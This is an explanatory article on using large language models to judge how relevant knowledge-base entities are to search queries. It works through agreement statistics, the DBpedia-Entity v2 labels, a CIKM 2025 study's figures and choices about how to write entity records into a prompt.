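# Using a large language model to judge the relevance of knowledge-base entities

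## Relevance labels, entity records and the reasons for using an LLM

A knowledge base stores facts about entities such as people, places, products, drugs and organisations. Many search systems use one to answer a query with a list of entities, ordered from best match to worst. To evaluate the list, somebody has to judge which entities answer the query. People did this for decades, but since about 2022 large language models (LLMs), programs that write text in reply to an instruction, or prompt, have taken over a growing share of the work. An LLM used as a relevance judge takes a query and one item and outputs a label for how well the item answers the query.

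Search teams use relevance labels to compare systems and keep the better one, and as examples for training a ranking model. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023), which describes labelling at Microsoft's search engine Bing, treats labels as essential to both uses. Wrong labels affect the two uses differently. When teams compare systems, a wrong label matters mainly if it favours one system over another, and scattered mistakes tend to cancel in the average. A ranking model, however, learns from every label, including the wrong ones. *Humans Optional?* (Dietz and Dalton, 2020) cites earlier work in which automatically built label sets differed in quality between the two purposes.

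### One query and three entities

For the query "Who is the mayor of Berlin?", typed on 5 December 2026, a system might return the entities Kai Wegner, Michael Müller and the office of Governing Mayor of Berlin, the mayor's formal title. Each has an entity record, which contains everything the knowledge base holds on that entity: its name, a description, attributes such as a date of birth, and links to other entities. Many knowledge bases store each fact as a triple of subject, predicate and object, for example (Berlin, mayor, Kai Wegner).

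| Entity | Part of its record | Binary label | Graded label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kai Wegner | Politician, born 1972; Governing Mayor of Berlin since 27 April 2023, no end date | relevant | 2 |
| Governing Mayor of Berlin | Public office, created 1951; incumbent: Kai Wegner | not relevant | 1 |
| Michael Müller | Politician, born 1964; Governing Mayor of Berlin, 11 December 2014 to 21 December 2021 | not relevant | 0 |

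A relevance label is the grade for a query-entity pair. Here, 2 means the entity is the answer, 1 means its record leads the searcher to the answer, and 0 means neither.

These labels will go out of date. The 2 in the first row will become a 0 once Wegner's successor takes office. *Berlin bekommt neuen Regierungschef* (Knauth, 2026) reports that Wegner gave up his candidacy before Berlin's September election but stays in office until a new city government forms. The Left, the Greens and the Social Democrats were still in coalition talks on 4 December, according to *Rot-Grün-Rot schwört Berlin auf Sparkurs ein* (Rada, 2026). The parties hope to finish in January, and the Left's Elif Eralp wants to succeed Wegner, according to the dpa news-agency report *Koalitionsvertrag soll bis Anfang 2027 stehen*.

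### How a test collection comes about

One query proves little about a search system, so researchers build test collections, which contain a fixed body of items, a fixed set of queries, and labels recording how relevant items are to the queries. Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, date the method to the 1960s and note that the items and queries are fairly easy to get. For entity search, the knowledge base already exists and query logs supply the queries. The labels are harder to get because nobody can label every entity for every query.

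Pooling avoids this. The organisers run several systems on the same queries, take the top of each list down to a fixed depth, merge the lists and remove duplicates. Assessors then label only what is in the pool. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) describes a recent case at TREC, the evaluation campaign of the US standards institute NIST. Nineteen teams submitted 77 runs, a run being one system's ranked lists for all the queries, and the organisers pooled the top 20 passages from each. With no overlap, there would be 1,540 passages per query, but the queries that people labelled in full had 332 on average.

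Anything outside the pool counts as non-relevant, so a later system gets no credit for finding a good entity that all earlier systems missed. Dietz and Dalton conclude that absolute scores deserve little trust and that only differences between systems are reliable.

Entity collections are built the same way. In TREC's Complex Answer Retrieval track, assessors labelled the top-ranked entities from every participating system, along with the passages. DBpedia-Entity v2 is another human-labelled collection, and its entities come from a knowledge base extracted from Wikipedia.

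Dietz and Dalton also tried doing without assessors. They took the title of a Wikipedia page or a textbook chapter as the query and counted every entity mentioned on the page as relevant. They then used these labels to produce a system ranking, which is an ordering of the competing systems, and compared it with the ranking from human labels. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so 1 means identical rankings. Tau was 0.89 for entities and 0.93 for passages. Crude labels can evidently rank systems well, at least for this kind of query, where the searcher wants an overview of a topic such as urban sprawl and dozens of entities may be relevant. The mayor query has only one answer, so counting every entity on a page about Berlin as relevant would mislabel many of them.

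### Binary, graded and pairwise labels

A relevance label can be binary (relevant or not relevant) or graded, with more than two values. TREC's passage tracks use four grades, from 0 for a passage that has nothing to do with the query to 3 for a passage that is dedicated to the query and contains the answer.

Researchers often merge grades into binary labels, but they use different cutoffs, so a binary agreement figure means little unless the cutoff is known. *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024), which presents an open-source relevance judge, counts grades 0 and 1 as non-relevant. Thomas and colleagues, who use a three-grade scale, count grades 1 and 2 as relevant. The office of Governing Mayor, which has a grade of 1, would be relevant if the relevant label starts at grade 1 but non-relevant if it starts at grade 2.

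All of these labels are pointwise, meaning the judge sees one item at a time. In pairwise judging, it sees two and picks the better one. Thomas and colleagues point out that people find it easier to give a preference than an absolute grade, and that preferences are unaffected by differences in scale, such as one labeller using 1 to 5 and another 0 to 99. However, pairwise judging can require far more labels. A pool of 332 items needs 332 pointwise labels but contains 54,946 possible pairs. A preference also doesn't show whether either item is useful. For the mayor query, the office is a better result than Müller, but a system that returned only those two would have missed the answer.

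### Scoring a ranked list

Precision at *k* is the share of the first *k* results that are relevant. Suppose system A returns Müller, Wegner and the office, in that order, while system B returns Wegner, the office and Müller. With the binary labels above, both systems have a precision at 3 of one third, although B's ranking is better.

Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, takes both order and grade into account. Each result contributes its grade divided by a discount, log2(position + 1), which grows from 1 for the first place to about 1.58 for the second and 2 for the third. The sum is divided by the sum for the best possible order, so a list in that order scores 1. System A gets 0 + 2/1.58 + 1/2, or about 1.76. The best order gives 2 + 1/1.58 + 0, or about 2.63. A's nDCG is therefore 0.67, and B, which has the best order, scores 1.

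If a relevance judge gives Müller a 2 because his record contains the words "Governing Mayor of Berlin", it overrates him, meaning that it assigns a higher label than the human one. System A then has a perfect list and scores 1, while B drops to 0.97, so one wrong label reverses the system ranking on this query. Such errors may cancel out over hundreds of queries, unless one system is especially prone to returning former office-holders.

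### Comparing the judge with people

Researchers check a relevance judge by comparing its output with reference labels that people gave to the same query-entity pairs. The counts below are invented and cover 100 pairs.

| | People: relevant | People: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM: relevant | 18 | 16 | 34 |
| LLM: not relevant | 2 | 64 | 66 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly relevant pairs that the judge labels relevant, which is 18 of 20, or 0.90. Specificity is the share of truly irrelevant pairs that it labels irrelevant, which is 64 of 80, or 0.80. Precision, the share of the judge's "relevant" labels that are correct, is much lower, at 18 of 34, or 0.53.

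The two sides agree on 82 pairs out of 100. That sounds good until one notices that a judge with the single answer "not relevant" would agree on 80. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

People label 20% of the pairs relevant, and the LLM labels 34% relevant. They would agree by chance on "relevant" in 0.20 × 0.34 of cases and on "not relevant" in 0.80 × 0.66, for a total of 0.596. With an observed agreement of 0.82, kappa is (0.82 − 0.596) / (1 − 0.596), or 0.55. The judge that always gives the same answer has a kappa of 0.

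Kappa also depends on the share of items that are relevant. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same but only 5 pairs in 100 are relevant, kappa falls to 0.25 and precision to 0.19. The best prompt template that Thomas and colleagues tried on TREC documents, with an in-house version of GPT-4, reached a kappa of 0.64. Their sample held 1,000 documents of each of three grades, so two thirds counted as relevant, compared with under 6% in the full set of labels. Kappa values from this sample are a fair way to compare prompts, but 0.64 is a poor estimate of the agreement to expect on an ordinary pool.

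People also disagree with each other about relevance. Thomas and colleagues used older TREC data to compute a kappa of 0.52 between two groups of trained assessors. Human reference labels are therefore inexact, and no relevance judge can be expected to match them perfectly.

An LLM's labels can rank systems much as human labels do, even when the two agree only moderately on individual passages. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues ran UMBRELA on passages from five years of TREC and found binary kappas of only 0.42 to 0.50 against human labels. The system rankings by nDCG over the first ten results still correlated strongly with the human ones, with a tau of 0.87 to 0.94.

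### Why LLM judging spread

Cost was the first reason for using an LLM. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) reports that judging more than 86,000 pooled documents for one TREC collection with 50 queries took over 700 hours of assessors' time and cost about 15,000 US dollars. That is only about half a minute and 17 cents per document, but the total is expensive for a team that wants to test a new system every week. Crowd workers charge less but make more mistakes. Clicks cost almost nothing, but they are noisy and biased.

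Thomas and colleagues disclosed in a 2023 paper that Bing had used LLMs, together with expert human labellers, for most of its offline measurements since late 2022. The team collected judgments from real searchers about their own queries, then chose the model and prompt that agreed with them best. By the team's figures, the LLM was 28% more accurate than typical crowd workers, and Microsoft's own employees were 24% more accurate. Employees cost eight times as much as crowd workers, while the LLM cost a twentieth as much. These figures come from one company, using private data and its best prompt. Bing also has people relabel a sample of the LLM's output every week.

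Faggioli and colleagues were warier, and set out arguments on both sides in the same year. One of their worries was that many LLMs learn from much the same web text, so five models may all make a mistake that five people would not all make. They also worried about pages that match a query but are false. A page that recommends lemons as a cure for cancer closely matches a query about lemons and cancer, but a careful assessor would still mark it down.

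Outsiders could not rerun Bing's experiments because the model was private. UMBRELA filled that gap in 2024 by using OpenAI's publicly available GPT-4o with a prompt modelled on Bing's. TREC used it the same year, in the evaluation with the 77 runs. NIST assessors labelled passages for 27 queries entirely by hand, and UMBRELA labelled passages for all 301. On the 27 shared queries, the system rankings from the two sets of labels correlated highly, although the assessors were stricter. They gave a 0 to an average of 172 passages per query, compared with 108 for UMBRELA. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues also tried two mixed arrangements, one in which the LLM first discarded some passages and one in which it first suggested labels. To their surprise, neither brought the ranking closer to the manual one. This comparison is rough because each arrangement used a different set of about thirty queries.

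Rahmani and colleagues later released 42 sets of LLM labels for TREC passages. Many of the labelling methods ranked the retrieval systems in a consistent order, but some gave higher scores than others. They also warn that evaluation becomes circular when the same LLM both ranks the results and judges them.

### How an entity differs from a passage

Nearly all of this evidence comes from 2023 and 2024 models judging web pages and passages, so applying it to entities is an inference that calls for caution. The TREC passages are 500 to 1,000 characters of connected prose, and a relevant one contains an answer. An entity usually is the answer, but its record may have no sentence stating that. The record may consist of a name, one line of description and a set of fields. Before an LLM can read these, someone has to write them out as text (serialisation) and choose which fields to include. If they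 leave out the end date of Müller's term, his record looks much like Wegner's.

Shared names also make relevance harder to judge. So many people are called Michael Müller that an encyclopedia may need to add a profession and a year of birth to identify one of them. A passage normally includes context, but two short records with the same name may differ in only one field.

On the other hand, code can check an entity's fields in ways that it cannot check prose. Without an LLM, a few lines of code can test whether an entity has held the office of Governing Mayor of Berlin, and whether the term had begun or ended by the date of the query. But the code cannot settle whether the office itself deserves a 1 or a 0, or whether the searcher meant the German capital or Berlin, New Hampshire, which has its own mayor.

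## How closely LLM labels match human labels on entities

The most direct test of an LLM judge on entities compares its labels with the human labels in DBpedia-Entity v2. Most of these came from crowd workers, who often disagreed, so the judge's score is hard to interpret without knowing how people produced the labels.

### The human labels in DBpedia-Entity v2

*DBpedia-Entity v2* (Hasibi, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2017) is built from the 4.6 million entities in the October 2015 English release of the DBpedia knowledge base that had both a title and a short abstract. Its queries came from older evaluation campaigns and fall into four types.

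| Query type | Queries | Example | Relevant entities per query (grade 1) | Highly relevant (grade 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entity | 113 | brooklyn bridge | 12.5 | 3.0 |
| Keywords | 99 | electronic music genres | 23.5 | 9.2 |
| List | 115 | Professional sports teams in Philadelphia | 18.1 | 12.7 |
| Question | 140 | Who is the mayor of Berlin? | 28.4 | 29.8 |

The collection includes the question about the mayor of Berlin. In October 2015 the answer was Michael Müller, so a grade of 2 for him would be correct in this collection. An LLM judging in 2025 might grade him lower if it relied on its training instead of the record, and that would count as an error in the comparison.

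The team built the pool from the top 20 entities from each of 37 older runs and 13 new systems, plus every entity marked relevant in the first version of the collection. For the questions, they also ran hand-written database queries to fetch up-to-date answers. This produced 50,516 query-entity pairs, about 104 for each of the original 485 queries. The team then dropped 18 queries that no longer had any relevant entity, leaving 467. The released collection has labels for 49,280 pairs, according to *Graph-Embedding Empowered Entity Retrieval* (2025).

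Crowd workers saw the query, the entity's name, its abstract and a link to its Wikipedia page. They graded the entity from 0 to 2, using written definitions close to those in the mayor example. Under these definitions, an entity graded 2 also belongs among the top results, while one graded 1 can appear in the list but not at the top.

Five workers labelled each pair, at one cent per label. The labelling cost over 3,500 dollars in total, or about 7 cents a pair. To weed out careless workers, the job included hidden test questions, and workers had to get at least 70% of them right to stay on. To create these questions, three of the researchers labelled 400 random pairs and kept the 373 on which at least two of them agreed. On the other 27, the three researchers had presumably chosen three different grades.

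Agreement among the crowd workers was low, with a Fleiss' kappa (which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two labellers) of 0.32. Each label was the majority vote, or the rounded average if there was a tie. Hasibi and colleagues found that workers relied mainly on the abstract and the Wikipedia page they were shown. Workers were less likely than experts to find the answer when a query required closer reading or a second source.

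The team therefore had two experts judge each of about 8,000 pairs that either had no majority or had been called irrelevant by the crowd but highly relevant in older labels. The experts reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.48. They saw only disputed pairs, so they would probably have agreed more often on a random sample. Where the two experts differed, the team averaged their grades with the crowd's.

Some of the collection's labels are still wrong. *Query Interpretations from Entity-Linked Segmentations* (2021), a study of how to interpret ambiguous queries, calls some of them "noisy" and attributes the noise to crowdsourcing.

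### What human disagreement does to a judge's score

When the reference label is wrong, a judge that gives the right label is marked wrong. Suppose that 34% of pairs are truly relevant, and that each of five workers makes the right binary choice 80% of the time, independently of the others. Any two workers would then agree with a kappa of 0.34, close to the crowd's 0.32. Their majority vote would be right on 94% of pairs. A flawless judge would have a kappa of 0.87 against that vote, and a sixth worker as accurate as the first five would have 0.50.

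Voting removes much of the noise in individual workers' labels, so the final labels are easier to agree with than any one worker's. A judge could therefore score 0.50 against the final labels, well above the 0.32 between workers, and still be no better than another crowd worker.

This model simplifies the real collection. Workers tend to mislabel the same difficult pairs, which leaves more errors in the vote and lowers the score a perfect judge could get. The 0.32 also covers three grades, not two, and experts replaced some of the crowd's labels. The 0.87 and 0.50 are therefore rough guides to what a judge can achieve on DBpedia-Entity v2, not limits.

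The effect also appears in real data from *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026), which used OpenAI's o3 to label image-caption matches that three people had also labelled. Comparing o3 with the majority vote overstated how well it agreed with an individual person. Its kappa with each annotator was 0.57 to 0.61, slightly below the 0.64 to 0.68 between annotators. Researchers would need the five workers' separate labels, not just the final grade, to make the same comparison for entities.

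The gap between models and people can be wider. *NormasTCU* (2026), which introduces a Brazilian Portuguese search collection, reports kappas of 0.55 to 0.73 between pairs of human annotators, but only 0.32 to 0.53 between LLMs and people. These are weighted kappas, which penalise a two-grade difference more than a one-grade difference, so they can't be compared directly with the figures for DBpedia-Entity v2.

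### An LLM judge on the same pairs

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Entity Retrieval*, published at the CIKM 2025 conference, tests two open-weight models against the DBpedia-Entity v2 labels: Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The manuscript submitted for review gives figures only for Qwen and describes Llama's results as similar.

The researchers first tried the UMBRELA prompt, which was written for passages, and found that it worked poorly on entities, though they give no figures. They adapted it so that the model first estimates what the searcher probably wants, then compares the entity with that intent, factually or conceptually, and finally gives a grade. For the mayor query, the model would have to work out that the searcher wants the current head of Berlin's government before comparing Müller with that intent.

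Qwen graded the pairs twice, once with only the entity's title and once with the title and the DBpedia abstract. The title-only run mostly tests what the model remembers about an entity. In the second run, the model had roughly the same information as the crowd workers, but without the link to Wikipedia. For the binary labels, grades 1 and 2 count as relevant.

| Input | Kappa, binary | Kappa, three grades |
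|---|---|---|
| Title only | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Title and abstract | 0.46 | 0.30 |

The graded figures are lower because the judge must also distinguish a 1 from a 2, and ordinary kappa penalizes that mistake as much as confusing a 0 with a 2. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) reports the same pattern for documents.

The CIKM paper calls these results encouraging and places them within the range for passages. UMBRELA had binary kappas of 0.42 to 0.50 on TREC passages. The run with abstracts is within that range, but the title-only run falls just short. Results from other studies of text vary widely. *TRUE* (2025) proposes a labelling method and reports about 0.20 to 0.45 on sets of relevance and usefulness labels. *Formalized Information Needs* cites 0.64 for GPT-4.1 on news documents and adds that the models it tested did at least as well.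 Part of this variation comes from differences in cutoffs and in the share of relevant items, so these figures are weak evidence on whether entities are as easy to judge as passages, or harder.

When the model and people disagree, the human label isn't always the better one. For the query "Disney Orlando", the model gave the entity Greater Orlando a 1, while people gave it a 0. For "Austin Texas", people gave the state of Texas a 1, while the model gave it a 0. The widest gap among the paper's examples is for "Guitar Classical Bach", where the model gave the composer a 2 and people gave him a 0.

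The model's 2 for Bach looks too high, because someone who types that query probably wants guitar arrangements, not the composer's biography. But the human 0 is also odd, because the written definitions give a 1 to an entity that helps the searcher find the answer. The binary comparison simply counts this pair as a model error.

### What the abstracts changed

The paper's own counts contradict its explanation for the higher kappa. It reports that the number of irrelevant entities misclassified as relevant fell from 7,862 to 3,790 once the model had the abstracts, and suggests that abstracts help the model reject entities that merely resemble the query. If so, the abstracts would have improved its judgments of both relevant and irrelevant entities, since the model also found more of the relevant ones.

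But 7,862 and 3,790 must be the numbers of relevant entities that the model missed, not false positives. With titles only, the model correctly labelled 8,813 entities as relevant, and adding 7,862 gives 16,675. With abstracts, it correctly labelled 12,885 as relevant, and adding 3,790 gives the same total. Both runs used the same pairs, so this total must be the number of truly relevant pairs. Hasibi and colleagues' averages support this, since 35.7 relevant entities per query over 467 queries come to about 16,670. If the numbers were false positives, adding them to the correct "irrelevant" labels would give 35,378 truly irrelevant pairs in one run and 27,374 in the other, which is impossible for the same set of pairs.

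The actual number of false positives can be calculated from the total number of pairs. The paper gives this total only as "over 50,000", but a total of about 49,220 reproduces both of its binary kappas, 0.3900 and 0.4623. The released collection has 49,280 pairs, and a few unusable answers could explain the difference of 60. Subtracting the relevant pairs leaves about 32,545 irrelevant ones, from which the rest of the table can be calculated.

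| | Title only | Title and abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant, and the judge agrees | 8,813 | 12,885 |
| Relevant, but the judge misses it | 7,862 | 3,790 |
| Irrelevant, but the judge accepts it | about 5,030 | about 8,960 |
| Irrelevant, and the judge agrees | 27,516 | 23,584 |
| Sensitivity | 53% | 77% |
| Specificity | 85% | 72% |
| Precision | 64% | 59% |
| Agreement | 74% | 74% |

With abstracts, the judge correctly identified about 4,070 more relevant entities but also labeled about 3,930 more irrelevant ones as relevant. The net gain was 140 correct labels out of more than 49,000. Labeling every entity irrelevant would match the human labels on 66% of the pairs, only 8 percentage points below Qwen's agreement rate.

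Kappa rose anyway because Qwen labelled more pairs relevant, 44% with abstracts compared with 28% with titles. People labelled 34% relevant. This change lowered the agreement expected by chance from 57% to 52%, so the same 74% agreement gives a higher kappa. The abstracts probably added some information, because sensitivity rose by 24 points and specificity fell by only 12. But Qwen went from undercounting relevant entities to overcounting them, and UMBRELA also overcounted relevant passages compared with the NIST assessors.

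The advantage of abstracts also depends on how many entities in the pool are relevant. About a third are relevant in DBpedia-Entity v2, compared with under 6% in the TREC document labels that Thomas and colleagues used. If only 5% of the pairs were relevant and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, kappa would be 0.17 with titles and 0.15 with abstracts, so titles would do slightly better. Specificity might be higher in practice, since a larger pool would contain many obviously wrong entities that are easy to reject. Still, a team with a different pool can't assume that abstracts will give better labels. A team that wants to miss as few relevant entities as possible has a stronger reason to include abstracts than one that needs its "relevant" labels to be correct.

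By Hasibi and colleagues' averages, about 6,870 pairs have a grade of 2 on the three-grade scale, which marks a direct answer. Qwen also gave a 2 to 2,636 of them (38%) when given titles and to 3,610 (53%) when given abstracts. The paper reports 2,480 false positives at that grade with titles and 3,389 with abstracts. If these figures are right, about half of Qwen's 2s were correct with either input.

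The same counts cast doubt on another of the paper's explanations, that the title-only judge overused grade 1 because it had too little context. That judge gave a 1 to about 8,700 pairs (its "relevant" labels minus its 2s), fewer than the roughly 9,800 that people did. With abstracts, the number rose to about 14,800. The judge seems to have used grade 1 too freely when it had more text, perhaps because a longer description contains more details that relate to the query.

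All of these entities have Wikipedia pages, which were very likely in the LLMs' training data. A model can't judge an internal part number by name if the number never appeared in its training data, so the title-only figures probably overstate how well an 8-billion-parameter model would label a company's own product or customer records. This is an inference, because the CIKM study contains no private records.

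### Why agreement with clicks shows little

The CIKM paper reports about 92% agreement between the LLM's labels and users' clicks. The clicks come from LaQuE, a dataset of more than two million queries. Arabzadeh, Bigdeli and Bagheri built LaQuE from ORCAS, a public collection of 18 million query-page pairs based on clicks in a web search engine. They kept the clicks that led to English Wikipedia pages and matched those pages to DBpedia entities. Each query has 1.08 entities on average, all of which count as relevant.

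The CIKM study drew 15,000 of these queries at random, with 16,218 clicked entities. Qwen judged 14,910 of the entities (91.9%) relevant with titles only and 14,888 (91.8%) with abstracts.

The sample contains no irrelevant entities, so the judge can't make a false positive. A program that always answered "relevant" would score 100%. Qwen's 92% measures sensitivity and gives no information about specificity. The paper acknowledges that the clicks are one-sided and that kappa can't be computed from them, but its abstract still describes the result as replicating user click patterns.

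Even as a measure of sensitivity, the 92% on LaQuE overstates how well the model does in general. The same model, also with titles only, found just 53% of the relevant entities in DBpedia-Entity v2. LaQuE is probably easier because many of its queries name the entity, such as "aaron in the bible" for Aaron and "common krait snake" for the common krait. Most of these can be judged by matching words alone. In DBpedia-Entity v2, the judge has to recognise that a team belongs in a list of Philadelphia's sports teams, or that an entity is merely helpful.

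The main effect of the abstracts was to make the judge label far more entities as relevant, which added thousands of false positives on the human-labeled data. This effect is also hidden in LaQuE's click data, where the abstracts changed the result by 22 pairs out of 16,218.

Another weakness of clicks is that they reflect more than relevance. *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (2025) points out that they also reflect a page's authority and quality. People also click by mistake or out of curiosity. To look for such cases, the CIKM researchers used Qwen and Llama as judges, each with and without abstracts, and collected the clicked entities that at least three of these four configurations had called irrelevant. They found 420, or 2.6% of the sample. In one case, a search for "Palm Springs Florida" led to the page on Palm Springs, California. In another, someone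 looking for John Bundy clicked on the serial killer Ted Bundy.

These look like real mismatches, but others are less clear. Someone who searched for "Brad Pitt Vegan" clicked on a list of vegans, which seems a sensible place to check. Agreement among three of the four judgments doesn't settle such a case, because two models given similar text may misread it in the same way.

The researchers then asked Qwen why people had clicked. The prompt stated that the entity was irrelevant, so the answers can't be used to check that judgment. The most frequent explanation was that the result had been prominent on the page, but the model was given only the query and the entity, not the page layout. The paper notes that no human has validated these explanations, and they are better treated as guesses.

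A useful test on LaQuE would also need irrelevant entities. Researchers could use the entities that a search system returned and nobody clicked. But some of those would be good answers that users overlooked, especially since most queries have only one clicked entity, so people would still have to label a sample.

### Whether stronger models do better

Qwen3 8B was a small model even in 2025, so its kappa of 0.46 is weak evidence of how closely the leading models of late 2026 match human labels. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison on DBpedia-Entity v2 with one of those models. Two studies from 2026 are similar, but one has no human labels and the other has a different research question.

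Chatterjee (2026), in *Entities as Retrieval Signals*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o Mini and Gemma 3 27B grade entities for queries from Robust04, a TREC collection of news articles. Each model received the query, a longer description of what the searcher wanted, and the entity's Wikipedia title and first paragraph. The models graded each entity from 0 to 2 on whether it was a useful topical signal for finding relevant documents, not on whether it answered the query. The prompt told them not to reward generic concepts. For a query about fuel taxes, "Motor Fuel Tax" would be a good signal and "United States" a poor one.

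All three models gave the same grade to 74.5% of the pairs, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.445. For both figures to hold, one grade must be much more common than the others, which makes agreement by chance likely. Claude and GPT-4o Mini agreed most, with a kappa of 0.56, while Gemma's kappa was 0.41 with Claude and 0.43 with GPT-4o Mini. Chatterjee used the majority vote of the three models as training labels for an entity ranker.

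No people graded these pairs, so the figures measure consistency, not accuracy. Models can agree with each other and still differ from people. In *NormasTCU*, LLM labellers had weighted kappas of 0.63 to 0.91 with each other but 0.32 to 0.53 with people. Some of the LLM pairs were the same model with two different prompts, which explains part of the high agreement among the LLMs but not the low agreement with people. On Chatterjee's task, the models didn't agree especially well with each other, so either at least one of them was often wrong or the question allowed more than one reasonable answer.

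The other study, *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026), does have human labels. It tested LLMs on entity alignment, which means deciding whether two records from different knowledge bases describe the same thing. In one example, an LLM wrongly matched a record for the 2001 film *The Fast and the Furious* with one for the whole film series, with a confidence of 8 out of 10. The two records share a name and a director.

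The two researchers independently scored 102 pairs and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.90. They then compared three models' scores with the average of their own.

| Judge | Kappa with the human average |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.87 |

The strongest model agreed with the average of the two people's labels almost as closely as the two people agreed with each other. This comparison slightly favours the model, because an average is easier to agree with than one person. The sample is also small, and about half of its pairs were matches, a far higher share than in most real candidate lists. The human reference was right on all 50 matching pairs but on only 43 of the 52 others, so a judge that correctly labelled the remaining nine as different entities would have had a lower agreement score. The models did much worse at another task in the same study,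 in which the prompt showed an alignment system's decision and the model had to judge whether it was correct. In many settings they gave higher scores to the wrong decisions than to the right ones.

For relevance labels, the ranking of the models is more informative than the kappas. Stronger models agreed more with people on the same pairs, and this likely holds for relevance too. But GPT-4o-mini, a small and older model, already reached 0.74 on alignment, so much of the gap between that and Qwen's 0.46 on relevance probably comes from the task. Choosing between a 1 and a 0 for "Disney Orlando" is partly a matter of taste, whereas whether two records describe the same film has a factual answer.

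A stronger model would therefore probably score above 0.46 on DBpedia-Entity v2, but it is hard to predict by how much. A very high score would be suspect, because the labels have been public since 2017 and may be in a recent model's training data. Beyond a certain point, a higher score would also mean that the model was reproducing the crowd's mistakes. A cleaner experiment would collect labels for new query-entity pairs from several people, keep each person's labels separate, and compare the model with each person.

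## Writing the entity record into the prompt

The prompt for the mayor query could present Michael Müller's entity record in any of these forms.

As a sentence:

```
Michael Müller is a politician, born in 1964, who was Governing Mayor
of Berlin from 11 December 2014 to 21 December 2021.
```

As triples:

```
(Michael Müller, occupation, politician)
(Michael Müller, year of birth, 1964)
(Michael Müller, position held, term 1)
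(term 1, office, Governing Mayor of Berlin)
(term 1, start date, 2014-12-11)
(term 1, end date, 2021-12-21)
```

As JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs:

```
{"name": "Michael Müller",
 "occupation": "politician",
 "year_of_birth": 1964,
 "positions_held": [
   {"office": "Governing Mayor of Berlin",
    "start_date": "2014-12-11", "end_date": "2021-12-21"}]}
```

The facts are the same, but the triples need an extra item, "term 1", because the office and its dates don't fit into a single triple. An export that writes only (Michael Müller, position held, Governing Mayor of Berlin) loses the end date that justifies grading him 0.

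Most of the evidence on these choices comes from question answering, fact checking and product search. We are inferring that it also applies to language models that judge entity relevance.

### Which fields to include

The shortest record is a name. *Automated Query-Product Relevance Labeling using Large Language Models for E-commerce Search* (Sachdev, Wen and colleagues, 2025) labelled products from the query and the product title alone, and its best set-up came close to human annotators on Walmart's Mexican search data. But a product title often contains more information than a personal name such as "Michael Müller". For example, "Ergonomic PU leather high back office chair with flip-up armrest" gives the material, the type of chair and two of its features.

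Further fields help a little even with products. *LORE* (2025) reports that its relevance model for online shopping was right on 84.7% of first attempts with the title alone. Adding attributes such as brand and material raised this to 85.5%, and adding the variants on sale, such as colours and sizes, raised it to 87.1%. *KuaiSearch* (2026) tested a very small model, Qwen3 0.6B, and measured the area under its precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.638 with the title to 0.643 with brand and seller added, and to 0.652 when detailed attributes were added as well.

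These gains may not carry over to a judge that works from a prompt alone. LORE's model was trained on labelled examples, so it could learn which fields to ignore. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Entity Retrieval*, Qwen had no such training, and the abstracts added thousands of false positives.

A knowledge base with hundreds of attributes needs a way to choose which ones go in the prompt. LORE counted which attribute names occurred often across products, asked a large Qwen model eight times whether each one was useful for judging relevance, and kept the names that got at least four yes votes. This takes eight calls per attribute name instead of a decision for every product, and a person can read through the resulting list. For entities that are people, the list should include positions and their dates, because many queries are about who holds an office now.

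It also helps to know what the human labellers saw. In *Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment in Product Search* (2024), annotators saw a picture of the product, its title and a few attributes, while the researchers trained their models on text fields. If an annotator marked a dress irrelevant because the picture showed the wrong shade of green, no choice of text fields will reliably reproduce that label.

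### How many linked entities to include

Links are harder to limit than attributes because each one leads to another record with links of its own. The most detailed evidence comes from *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026), which uses 125 questions about entities in Wikidata, a large public knowledge base. Each question came with a correct database query, which Canedo used to find the triples that lead to the answer, called the answer path. Canedo then added true facts about nearby entities to make a set of about 50 triples.

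Six models answered the questions: Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. Their scores are F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, calculated on the words of the answer, where 1 is perfect.

Adding extra triples made no measurable difference as long as the answer path was in the prompt. On the 77 questions that Canedo ran at all three sizes, F1 was 0.75 with the answer path alone, 0.74 with 25 triples and 0.73 with 50. In a separate experiment, going from 50 to 200 triples changed F1 by only 0.007. Replacing all the extra triples with facts from an unrelated question changed F1 by only 0.003 for the four models in that test. Shuffling the triples had no measurable effect.

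A weaker model may cope less well with extra context. In *OMNIA*, Ieng, Sahri and colleagues (2026) asked Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, whether proposed new triples were true, and gave it similar triples from the same knowledge graph as context. F1 peaked with three of these and dropped substantially with more than five. In *Less but Sufficient*, Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026) found that the best amount of context depends on the model. On one set of complex questions, seven open models did as well with a compact set of facts as with a longer, relevance-ranked list that took four times as many prompt tokens (the word fragments that LLMs read). The stronger models, however, did better with the longer list.

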